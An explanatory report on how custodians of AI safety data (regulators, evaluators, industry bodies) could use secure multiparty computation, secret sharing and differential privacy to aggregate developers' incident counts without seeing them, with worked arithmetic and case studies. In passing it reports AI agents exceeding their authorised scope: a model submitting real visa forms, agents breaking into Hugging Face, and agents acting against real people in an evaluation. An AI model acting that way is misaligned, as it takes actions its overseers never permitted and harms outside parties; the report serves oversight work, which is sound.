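# Privacy-preserving computation and the custodians of AI safety data

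## What a custodian of AI safety data holds and what it needs to know

A custodian of AI safety data is a body outside the companies that train advanced AI models. It receives those companies' safety records, or computes on them, in order to publish findings or check the companies' claims. A regulator, government testing institute, non-profit evaluator or industry association can play this part. Privacy-preserving computation is a family of methods from cryptography, statistics and chip design that produce a result from data without showing the data to whoever receives the result. With these methods a custodian could, in principle, publish how often AI systems misbehave, or confirm that a company ran the tests it describes, without holding the underlying records. Some trust would still be needed, and some would shift from the custodian to chip makers, programmers and the people who approve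 each computation. The main thing to establish before building such a body is how far these methods reduce the need for trust and how far they only shift it to others.

Several custodians already exist or are planned. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for "serious incidents" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer (2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan their own body, which Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI,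 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*) compares to FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an information-sharing centre modelled on those in cybersecurity.

### The records, and why developers keep them back

**Incident reports** describe cases in which an AI system caused harm or could have. In a recent case described by Hoefer, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the incident itself, but developers have good reasons not to. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a company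 that shares an incident takes all the damage to its reputation, while everyone else benefits from the lesson. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that companies may fear exposing intellectual property, a fear that has already led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also cites uncertainty about legal liability.

**Test transcripts** record, step by step, what testers asked a model to do and what it wrote and did in response. They can show how a developer builds and steers its systems. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings says that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can overlap with what labs regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also reports that after OpenAI's agents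 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

**Usage logs** hold the conversations of ordinary customers, who have no say in how the logs are shared. Replacing names with codes does not fully protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that many developers delete logs early to save on storage or honour their privacy policies, so a custodian that asks for logs six months later may find that they no longer exist.

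**Secret test questions** often belong to the evaluator, who then has to keep them from the developer. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give three reasons: a developer could train its model on the questions and spoil the test, some questions involve sensitive topics such as biological weapons, and a private auditor may want to treat its questions as a business asset. A developer that writes its own questions has much the same reasons to keep them from a custodian.

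**Model weights** are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that widening access, even to a company's own auditors, could lead to catastrophic misuse and threaten national security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving outside auditors deep access to models and to internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, but acknowledges that this exposes the material to leaks, theft and sabotage.

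### Two jobs that need only an answer

A custodian uses this data in one of two ways. It may publish an aggregate finding, meaning a total, rate or trend across several developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that such findings narrow the gap between what industry and government know, and help both to coordinate a response. A custodian may instead check a developer's claim. Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it could turn out false and someone can bring evidence on it. An example is "The model we now sell is the one that passed the March safety test."

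An aggregate finding consists of a few numbers, and a check produces something close to a yes or a no. Both require computing on the records, but the custodian does not need to keep the records or even read them. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 pilot that comes close to this. Dailymotion, a French video platform, put data about its recommendation algorithm on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to write their code with. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation of their question, Dailymotion reviewed and approved it, and the researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They never saw the real data, but they had to trust that Dailymotion had uploaded the right data, and the company could have refused the question. Beers and Toner acknowledge this power of refusal and want legislation as a backstop.

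Totals are unlikely to be enough for investigating why a particular agent did what it did. METR and Redwood, for example, could hardly have done their work at OpenAI with totals alone.

In an invented example of the aggregate job, five developers, A to E, each count how often in one quarter an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) acted outside its authorised scope.

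| Developer | Actions outside authorised scope |
|---|---|
| A | 12 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 0 |
| D | 41 |
| E | 7 |
| **Total** | **63** |

The custodian wants to publish the total, 63. Developer D accounts for about two-thirds of it and has the most to lose if its figure is revealed. Existing law would probably not force any of the five developers to report, so their counts would be voluntary and they could withdraw. Sidhu and colleagues show that the EU definition requires harm that has actually happened, while most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an agent that strays and hurts nobody will usually fall outside both. California officials found that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026).

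The figures also depend on what counts as one event. During a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A developer with a similar episode could reasonably record it as one event or count each step separately. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. The five developers must agree on an answer before they add up their figures, and cryptography cannot provide one. The table also doesn't show whether C reported zero because its agent behaved well or because the company did not look for incidents.

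### The custodian that sees everything

In the simplest design, which Brundage and colleagues sketched in 2020, a trusted neutral third party signs a non-disclosure agreement with each developer, collects the private information and anonymises it. Because staff read the reports, they can notice that two developers mean different things by "scope", follow up an odd entry and use old data to answer new questions. The case for a more sophisticated scheme rests on five ways in which this one can fail.

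Theft is the most obvious risk. A single store of five competitors' transcripts and logs is a better target than any one competitor's own store. Brundage and colleagues recommend strong encryption for private entries in an incident database. This helps against outsiders, but the people who anonymise the records must first read them.

Those people can leak information, deliberately or not, or make private use of what they have learned without removing any documents. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear this from "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company, and that the measures under discussion include having lab employees watch them as they work and barring them from working at a rival lab at the same time. Such rules cannot control what evaluators remember after they leave.

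Even an honest custodian may be legally compelled to hand over its records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for a published report, for one that has to support reproduction, and for one that a court case requires. A custodian that holds the full version is an obvious target for a court order, and a non-disclosure agreement will not ordinarily block one. This risk is inferred more from how the law works than from documented cases involving AI custodians, but a developer's lawyers will raise it early.

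Favouritism is the hardest to detect. A custodian that knows D reported 41 can delay the publication, soften the wording, or warn D first, and it has a motive to do so if it depends on D's goodwill for next quarter's data. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and said that, apart from the redactions, their edits in response to OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Reuters reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. That is unusually candid, and there is no reason to think that only they face this pressure.

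Anonymising the reports before publication helps less here than elsewhere. European aviation law requires both reporting and the removal of identifying details, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites this as proof that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter. The same paper advises replacing narrative with categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. Aviation has a great many operators and flights, but with five developers and 63 events, readers would learn little from categories that broad, and any finer detail might identify D.

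### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) supplies the vocabulary for doing better. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. The paper describes problems that the custodian also faces. Anyone who receives a copy of some information gains control over its use, which the paper calls the copy problem. A single fact is also hard to share alone, because people usually need its context to believe it. A driver's licence, for example, shows a barman an address and a full name when he needs only proof of age. Likewise, a bare "12" from developer A is unconvincing, and the logs that would support it are full of customers' conversations. A trusted overseer eases both problems but creates another, the recursive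 oversight problem, because the overseer now knows more than anyone else and must itself be overseen.

They divide the task into five parts, and each has a counterpart in the custodian's work.

- *Input privacy* means that a party can process information that stays hidden from it. The custodian arrives at 63 without learning that D's figure was 41.
- *Output privacy* means that the recipient of a result cannot work backwards from it to the inputs. If the custodian broke the 63 events down by week and by customers' industry, a reader who knew the market might recognise D's one bad deployment. Input privacy does nothing to prevent this, since the leak is in what the custodian chose to publish.
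- *Input verification* means assurance that the data are genuine: that the 12 came from A, covers the right quarter and has not changed since A submitted it. A signature can establish origin. Whether A's agents really strayed 12 times is a much harder thing to establish.
- *Output verification* means assurance about the computation. An outsider can confirm that 63 is the sum of the five submitted figures and not a number that the custodian preferred.
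- *Flow governance* concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. Suppose the custodian decides next quarter to compute each developer's figure separately. A good design makes that impossible without the consent of the parties the rules name, much as a safe-deposit box may need several keys.

Verifying records usually requires seeing them, which conflicts with keeping them private. The 2020 paper's central claim is that newer tools reduce this conflict by letting an auditor test records it has no access to, and that "we need a copy of the data" will become a less convincing argument. The paper also cautions that the tools enforce whatever rules their designers choose, and those rules may serve the designers. For example, five developers could use flawless cryptography to publish only the totals that make them look good.

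*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI. It adds an "edit problem", in which a recipient cannot tell whether the holder altered information before passing it on. This matters when a company says that the model it runs today is the one the auditors approved. To address this, the paper proposes a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that a user's answers come from the registered version. It also proposes that groups pool information about accidents in a way that keeps each source anonymous but proves that the source belongs to a particular group, such as a company's staff. Its example is the many screenshots of Microsoft's Bing Chat on Twitter, some of them doctored, which left the public unsure what the system had done.

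These are proposals, and the paper reports no experiments. It notes that the field still lacked general-purpose software for widespread use. Two years later, Beers and Toner judge the technology mature enough that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. That judgment is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports, since their most advanced case, a trial between Anthropic and the UK institute, used a small public model from 2019 and a public set of biology questions.

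The main tools divide among the five parts as follows.

| Part | Tools that serve it |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate on random-looking pieces of each figure (secret shares); enclaves, protected areas of a computer that its operator is not supposed to be able to read; language models that read reports inside such an enclave |
| Output privacy | Differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to what the custodian publishes |
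| Input verification | Digital signatures; commitments, which are published fingerprints that expose later changes to the data |
| Output verification | Attestation, a chip's signed statement of which software an enclave is running; zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true and disclose nothing else |
| Flow governance | Rules and the people who apply them, with secret shares or enclaves to block any computation they have not approved |

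## Adding up developers' figures without any one party seeing them

Cryptographers worked out the theory of secure multiparty computation (MPC) in the 1980s, and since 2008 organisations have used it to run an auction, measure wage gaps and add up their losses from cyberattacks. To compute the custodian's total, each of the five developers splits its count into secret shares and sends each share to a different server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the servers' sums combine to give 63 without any server seeing a developer's count.

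### Splitting a count into shares

Suppose three organisations run one server each, and everyone does arithmetic modulo 101, which means subtracting 101 whenever a sum goes above 100. Developer A has a count of 12. It picks two random numbers between 0 and 100, 55 and 80, and works out the third number needed to bring the sum to 12. The first two add up to 135, which is 34 modulo 101, so the third is 79. A sends one number to each server, and the other developers do the same with their own counts.

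| Developer | Count (only the developer knows it) | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 55 | 80 | 79 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 60 | 24 |
| C | 0 | 70 | 11 | 20 |
| D | 41 | 33 | 90 | 19 |
| E | 7 | 88 | 5 | 15 |
| **Server's total, modulo 101** | | **64** | **44** | **56** |

Server 1 adds its column and gets 266, which is 64 modulo 101. The three servers publish 64, 44 and 56, which add up to 164, or 63 modulo 101. The method works because numbers can be added in any order, so summing the columns and then adding the results gives the same answer as recovering each developer's count and adding the counts.

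Suppose the operators of servers 1 and 2 secretly compare what D sent them. Their shares, 33 and 90, add up to 22 modulo 101, so D's count is 22 plus server 3's share, modulo 101. If server 3 holds 19, the count is 41. If it holds 79, the count is 0. Every count from 0 to 100 fits exactly one value of the missing share, and D's random choices made all of those values equally likely, so the two operators learn nothing about the count, however much computing power they have. The connections that carry the shares still need ordinary encryption, because an eavesdropper who collected all three shares could add them up.

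The modulus has to be larger than any total the servers might reach. If there were 163 events, the servers in the example would publish 62, and no one would notice the error. Real systems therefore use much larger moduli. A developer with nothing to report should send shares of zero, as C does here, since staying silent would reveal that its count is zero.

Splitting by addition works only if all three servers finish the job. If one operator loses its data before publishing, the quarter's figure is lost. Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, avoids this by letting a chosen number of shares suffice. It uses the fact that two points fix a straight line. D picks a random slope, say 25, and takes the line f(x) = 41 + 25x modulo 101, whose value at zero is D's secret. It sends f(1) = 66 to server 1, f(2) = 91 to server 2 and f(3) = 15 to server 3. Any two servers can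 recover the secret. The first two, for example, compute 2 × 66 − 91 = 41. One server alone has a single point, which is consistent with every possible secret. Adding two lines gives another line, so the servers can still add shares without talking to each other. To require more than two servers, a developer uses a curve of higher degree. With a line, the scheme survives the loss of one server, but two colluding operators can expose a count, whereas the additive scheme would need all three.

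### Operators who snoop and operators who cheat

A semi-honest operator runs the agreed program but studies everything that passes through its server. A malicious operator changes the program. Additive sharing keeps the counts secret from both, provided that at least one operator keeps its shares to itself, but a malicious operator can still change the total. If the operator of server 2 publishes 34 instead of 44, the combined figure falls from 63 to 53, and nobody can tell because 34 is exactly as plausible as 44.

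*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system for adding up private values from many phones, cars or browsers. It keeps the inputs private as long as one server is honest, but gives a correct result only if all of them are. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this limitation, arguing that guarding against cheating servers would weaken privacy and slow the system, and that when a handful of servers are run by known administrators, people can remove a bad one by other means. That is reasonable for traffic statistics, but less so for a figure that might influence a regulator or a share price. Stronger protocols attach a secret checksum to each share so that an altered total fails a test, and a custodian of safety data would have good reason to use one.

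### Multiplying and comparing

Servers can add shares without exchanging any messages, but multiplication is harder. If server 1 holds part of x and server 2 holds part of y, then xy includes the product of those two parts, which neither server can calculate alone.

Suppose the custodian weights each developer's count by a severity score, and keeps the scores secret so that developers cannot classify events to suit them. The servers hold shares of A's count, x = 12, and of its score, y = 3, and they want shares of 36. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after Donald Beaver. Beforehand, the servers receive shares of two random numbers a and b, and of their product c = ab. They then reveal to one another the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. Since a and b are random and unknown to the servers, d and e disclose nothing about x and y. The product follows from the identity

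xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each server multiplies its share of b by the public number d and its share of a by the public number e, then adds both products to its share of c. One server also adds d·e. With a = 50 and b = 30, c is 86 modulo 101, d is 63 and e is 74. The sum c + d·b + e·a + d·e is then 10,338, which is 36 modulo 101.

A triple can be used safely only once. If the servers used the same a to hide a second value, anyone could subtract one published difference from the other and learn the difference between the two secrets. Each multiplication therefore needs a new triple. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh note that the servers either get triples from a trusted dealer or generate them together with a resource-intensive protocol. A dealer is one more party to trust, because it knows a and can compute x if it sees d.

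Comparisons take far more work. To find out whether D reported more events than A, the servers must work with shares that don't reveal how large a count is, since the shares of 41 and 12 all look like random numbers between 0 and 100. The answer depends on the binary digits of the two counts, which the servers must use without seeing. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes a method built for a Danish auction. The servers create a large random number whose binary digits they hold as shares, use it to mask the difference between the two values, and reveal the masked result. From that result and the shared digits, they use repeated multiplication to work out a single digit that shows which value was larger. For 32-digit binary numbers this took fewer than 20 rounds of messages, and a refinement cut it to fewer than 10. An earlier method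 needed more than 100 rounds, and an addition needs none. A language model is much harder to run this way because it multiplies and compares billions of times.

Developers can often avoid the problem by doing the harder calculations themselves and encoding the results before they split anything. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh collect such encodings. If each developer submits both its count and the square of its count, the two totals give the average and the variance. If each submits a row of zeros with a single 1 in the band where its count falls, the totals show how many developers fall in each band. Yes-or-no questions can also be encoded. Suppose the custodian asks whether any developer's agent broke into an outside computer system this quarter. A developer whose answer is no submits a string of zeros, and one whose answer is yes submits a random string. The servers combine the strings so that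 each binary digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the strings have a 1 in that place. If the result is all zeros, the answer is no. Otherwise it is yes, and the custodian does not learn how many developers said yes, or which. With strings of 128 digits, the chance that a yes produces all zeros is negligible. Not every statistic has a short encoding, and Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that an exact median over a wide range does not.

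### Rejecting malformed submissions

Because the servers cannot see the counts, a developer can submit an invalid value. Suppose E, whose true count is 7, sends shares of 98. Modulo 101, 98 is the same as −3, so the total drops by 10 to 53, removing E's seven incidents and three of its competitors'. The servers cannot detect this from E's shares, which look like everyone else's.

Prio's main contribution is an efficient defence against invalid submissions, a proof that is split into shares and sent with the data. E submits its count together with the count's binary digits. Six digits allow any value from 0 to 63. (The modulus must then be at least 5 × 64 = 320, so 101 is too small.) Each digit d must satisfy d × (d − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. The digits must also add up to the count when weighted by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which rules out negative numbers.

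The servers could check this with one Beaver multiplication per digit, but E can save them most of the work. E knows the two inputs and the output of all six multiplications. It finds a curve f that passes through the six left-hand inputs and a curve g that passes through the six right-hand inputs, each with a random extra point to hide the values. It then multiplies the curves to get h and sends the servers shares of h, which must pass through the six outputs. From these and the shares they already have, the servers can build shares of f and g. They choose a random point r and test whether f(r) × g(r) = h(r), which takes a single multiplication however many digits there are. E can supply the triple for it, because a bad triple would not help E pass. If E cheated, the two sides agree at no more than 13 points, so in a number system with about 2^128 values E's chance of escaping detection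 is practically zero. The servers then confirm that the outputs themselves meet the conditions.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested the system on five servers around the world. Collecting private sums took 5.7 times as much work as collecting the data with no privacy, compared with 267 times for a system using more conventional proofs. Each respondent to a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions needed 26 milliseconds of computing. The proof shows only that a count is between 0 and 63, so E can still report 2 when the true count is 7.

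### Comparing lists

Developers sometimes need to compare lists as well as add up counts. For example, two developers that have banned customers for using a model in cyberattacks may want to know which customers they have both banned, without revealing the rest of their lists. A method called private set intersection lets them do this. Each developer learns only which entries the lists have in common and how long the other's list is.

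Developers cannot privately compare lists of email addresses just by swapping scrambled versions (hashes), since anyone can hash a guessed address and look for a match. In a common solution, developer A has a secret number a and developer B has a secret number b. Both use the same public formula to turn each address into a number h. A raises its numbers to the power a, B raises its own to the power b, and they exchange the results. Each then raises the numbers it received to its own secret power. All of these calculations are done modulo the same very large prime. Because (h^a)^b equals (h^b)^a, an address on both lists produces the same final number regardless of which power was applied first, and other addresses do not match. A cannot test guesses against B's numbers without knowing b.

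B can still cheat by adding a million guessed addresses to its list to learn which of them A has banned. The developers would need to agree on a maximum list length, or accept only entries signed by someone they both trust.

When there are few possible entries, the servers from the earlier example can combine the developers' lists. Suppose the five developers agree on a list of 200 known techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and each marks the ones it has seen. Using an encoding that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe, the servers can find either the techniques that all five have seen or those that at least one has. The second list is probably more useful to a custodian, since it shows the industry's combined exposure without showing whose safeguards failed.

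### What organisations have computed this way

Bogetoft and colleagues believe that their auction, in January 2008, was the first large practical use of MPC. Danish farmers held contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only processor, and cuts in EU support meant that many contracts needed to change hands. Farmers did not want Danisco to see their bids, because the bids would have revealed how profitable they were. Danisco wanted to be involved in the auction, partly because some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to the company. Hiring a consultancy as a go-between would have been expensive, so Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the research project SIMAP each ran a server, using Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two. The 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and about 12 secure comparisons found the price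 at which supply met demand. About 25,000 tons of production rights were traded. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* reports that the computation took about thirty minutes, although Bogetoft and colleagues say they did not time the real run. In their large test runs, decrypting shares took most of the time.

They had considered a simpler design, in which one party would remove the names from encrypted bids and another would decrypt them. They rejected it because Danisco could have learned even from nameless bids how farmers would respond to other prices. The same objection applies to the five AI developers' figures. If a shuffled list without names read 0, 3, 7, 12, 41, people in the industry could probably guess who reported 41. The auction ran every year until 2015, when the farmers no longer needed it, according to *World's First Commercial Use of Multi-Party Computation* by Partisia,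 a company that sells the technology.

Estonian technology companies used a similar arrangement to compare their financial results. They typed their figures into web forms, and each of three organisations received one share of every figure on its own machine. In Denmark, farmers had to download a small program, and a single database stored all the encrypted shares until the auction closed.

The Boston wage-gap study is the best evidence that MPC can persuade organisations to share figures they would otherwise withhold. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to compare pay across companies, and many of them supported the idea, but no third party was at first willing to receive the raw salary data (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*). The organisations approached feared lawsuits against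 the companies and against themselves (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024, *PETs in Practice*). Would-be custodians of AI safety data might well have the same fear, so a design in which the custodian holds nothing may also help to recruit one.

In the Boston system, an employee opens a web page and enters the company's pay totals by gender, ethnicity and job level, and the browser adds a large random number to each total. Boston University receives the disguised totals. The council receives the random numbers, encrypted so that the university cannot read them. In 2017 the study covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce, and found that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar earned by white men. Companies typically had two weeks to submit. The computation was basic statistics, but the project took two years to launch, and much of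 that time went to explaining the method to cautious companies. Borman, speaking for the council in Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), says that employers hand over their data because of the platform's security.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes how Massachusetts has since adopted the system statewide. The law now requires private and public employers with 100 or more staff to submit wage data. The university receives the disguised totals, and an independent third party receives the random numbers. The arrangement is relevant to a custodian because it combines mandatory reporting with cryptography that limits what each report exposes.

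A related project in Boston shows how hard it is to correct mistakes in data that no one can see. Nine companies were reporting their spending with minority-owned businesses when one of them entered a figure above the system's limit of 2^32 − 1, or about 4.3 billion. Lapets and colleagues raised the limit during the session without exposing any figures. They learned only that one company's figure was over the original limit, which its public earnings reports already implied. They warn that recovering from a wrong submission is often impossible.

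MIT's SCRAM project comes closest to AI incident reporting, because it dealt with security failures that companies prefer to hide. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* says people learn little from cyberattacks because companies are afraid to report them. In 2020 seven billion-dollar companies supplied internal data on their security incidents, according to Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020). MIT's computers analyzed the encrypted data without being able to read it, and the result stayed locked until every participant separately unlocked it, as Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains. The companies therefore did not have to trust MIT to keep their secrets, and any one of them could block the result. A copy of MIT's announcement carried by Finadium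 reports that three kinds of security failure, including failures to prevent malware attacks, had each caused total losses of more than $1 million. The developers in the example could use the same design to count agent failures, but D, which has the most reason to suppress the total, could block it.

The financial economist Andrew Lo, who worked on SCRAM, had proposed something similar for banks nine years earlier. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) observe that the finance industry protects its methods through trade secrecy rather than patents, and that this secrecy can hide dangerous risks from regulators. They develop ways for banks to publish combined measures, such as an index of their capital or borrowing, without a trusted third party. AI developers guard their methods in much the same way, and a regulator worried about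 the whole industry may also care more about the combined figure than about any one company's.

The closest thing to a ready-made standard is a pair of drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how two servers should collect and add up shares from many participants. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the underlying calculations, which include a descendant of Prio and its checks for malformed submissions. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that the timing of a submission can reveal that something has happened, so they recommend submitting at regular intervals whether or not there is anything to report. They also require a minimum number of reports in each total but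 let whoever runs the system choose the number. They had large populations of devices in mind, and five developers is a very small group by comparison.

None of these projects handled AI safety data, and the uses that Bluemke and colleagues suggest in AI governance are only proposals. The arithmetic would be simpler than in the Danish auction, because the five developers need only a sum. Judging by the Boston project, most of the work would probably be in persuading companies to take part and agreeing on definitions, including what counts as one event.

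### Who must still be trusted

Every scheme described here depends on a non-collusion assumption, meaning that the people holding the pieces of a secret will not pool them. Mayank Varia, who leads Boston University's work for Massachusetts, explains MPC with ten people standing in a circle who want to know their average salary. The first adds a secret random number to her salary and tells the result to the next person, who adds his own salary and passes on the new sum. This continues round the circle until the total returns to the first person, who subtracts her random number. The method fails if the people on either side of you compare the sums they know, because the difference is your salary, and you would never find out because the comparison leaves no trace.

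Operators have had different reasons not to collude. In Boston, Himmelsbach and colleagues explain, the university and the council depend on their reputations, and collusion would expose both to legal liability. Lapets and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable when the operators have no incentive to collude, for instance because both want the initiative to succeed. A shared interest in success seems the weaker kind of protection, because two well-meaning organisations might be tempted to pool their shares to find out why a total looks wrong. In Denmark the farmers could rely on their own association to keep its shares from Danisco, because the two sides negotiated against each other every year. A custodian would do well to copy that arrangement, perhaps by giving one server to a government testing institute, another to the developers' trade association and a third to a university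 or campaign group that is known to criticise both.

The choice of operators therefore matters as much as the protocol. A custodian that hires three contractors to run its three servers can probably get the shares from them, because it controls their contracts. It could then see everything, as a single custodian would, but at greater expense. Each developer needs at least one operator that it believes will refuse to collude, which in practice means giving every developer a say in the choice. Geoghegan and colleagues' draft partly provides for this by sending the settings of each calculation with the data, so that participants can check them and refuse to take part.

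Bluemke and colleagues suggest sharing control among several parties and mention funding bodies as candidates. But a funder is a poor candidate if it holds one share and pays the salaries of the people who hold the others. It is also risky to have one company supply the cloud computers for all three servers, or one team write all the software, because a single fault or dishonest employee could then expose every share. Developers can protect themselves a little by writing their own program for splitting their counts, whereas the Danish farmers had to use the one they were given.

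A court or a government could also reach all the operators at once if they are in the same country. Putting one server abroad makes this harder, unless the governments cooperate. Keeping less data is a better defence. Geoghegan and colleagues note that a server can keep just its running total instead of storing complete reports. If the three operators in the example delete each share once they have added it, a court order served a year later will produce only their totals, 64, 44 and 56. An order that arrives before the end of the quarter is more dangerous, because it could require them to keep the shares.

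The five developers could also run the servers themselves. Each would split its count into five shares, keep one and send one to each competitor. The other four would all have to cooperate to learn D's count, and if they did, they could get it anyway by subtracting their own counts from the published total. For a plain sum, the non-collusion assumption would therefore add no risk beyond that of publishing the total. AI developers have the technical staff for this, which the Boston companies lacked. However, the custodian would have to accept a total that came entirely from the companies it is supposed to be checking. The last developer to publish its server's result would also know the true total before anyone else, and could withhold its result or change it to produce a total it liked better.

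## What a published total reveals, and when noise can hide it

The servers in the example can compute the total, 63, without learning any developer's count. Once the custodian publishes that total, though, each developer can subtract its own count from it. A subtracts its 12 and learns that the other four had 51 events between them. D subtracts its 41 and learns that no competitor had more than 22. If A, B, C and E share their counts, they can subtract their combined 22 and get D's count exactly.

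None of this breaks the protocol, because a secure computation, by definition, lets each participant learn the result and whatever it can deduce from the result and its own input, as *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) explains. The paper studies the average salary, the calculation behind the Boston wage-gap study. It treats the average as a sum, because anyone who knows how many companies took part can multiply the average by that number to get the total. Each company's figure is harder to guess when more companies take part, and the custodian has only five, compared with 114 in Boston.

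### Subtracting one release from another

A series of totals reveals more than a single one. Suppose E drops out after the first quarter. To keep the trend comparable, the custodian reissues the first quarter's total without E, as 56. Anyone who saw the original 63 can work out that E had 7, without being a developer or colluding with one. The same happens if a sixth developer joins and supplies its past figures.

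If the custodian does not revise the old total, readers can only estimate the departing developer's count, because the other developers' counts also change from quarter to quarter. The estimate can still be damaging. If D left and the next total was 24, most people in the industry would infer that most of the previous 63 had come from D.

Statisticians call this kind of subtraction differencing, and putting contributors into broader groups does not always prevent it. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that other leading researchers co-signed, describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing any single firm, statisticians publish the number of beer-related workers in each town and the county totals for brewing and for bottling, so each figure combines two firms. A reader who knows one firm's headcount can subtract it from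 the town's total to get the headcount of the other firm in that town, and from the county total for its trade to get that of the equivalent firm in the other town. One more subtraction gives the fourth firm's headcount. A custodian that published incidents both by type of agent and by type of customer could expose a developer in the same way.

Readers can also combine a release with other information. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a database without names. She matched gender, postcode and birth date against the public voter roll.

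### Differential privacy

One defence against subtraction is to publish a number that is slightly wrong. Differential privacy, first defined in 2006, gives a way to decide how wrong it has to be. According to NIST, it means the outcome will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data.

The formal definition concerns a procedure M that takes a dataset and produces a partly random result. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ only in one contributor's data, and for any set S of possible results,

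Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

Any result can be at most e^ε times as likely with a contributor's data as without that data, where ε is epsilon and e is about 2.718. This limit is about 1.11 times for an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 times for an epsilon of 1, and 22,000 times for an epsilon of 10. Smaller values of epsilon therefore give more protection.

The inequality limits how much a reader can learn. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that D contributed to the total. After seeing a result published with an epsilon of 1, the rival can be at most 73% sure either way. This holds even if the rival knows every other developer's count, so the guarantee still applies if four developers pool their counts to learn about the fifth.

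To apply the definition to a sum, the custodian needs to know its sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor can change the true answer. It then adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls away evenly on both sides. The probability density of a random number z is

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b), where b = sensitivity / ε

and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is about 1.41 × b. The reason this works is fairly simple. Adding or removing one contributor moves the true total, and the peak with it, by no more than the sensitivity. At any given published value, the height of the curve then changes by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity / b), which is e^ε.

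### Hiding a developer or hiding an incident

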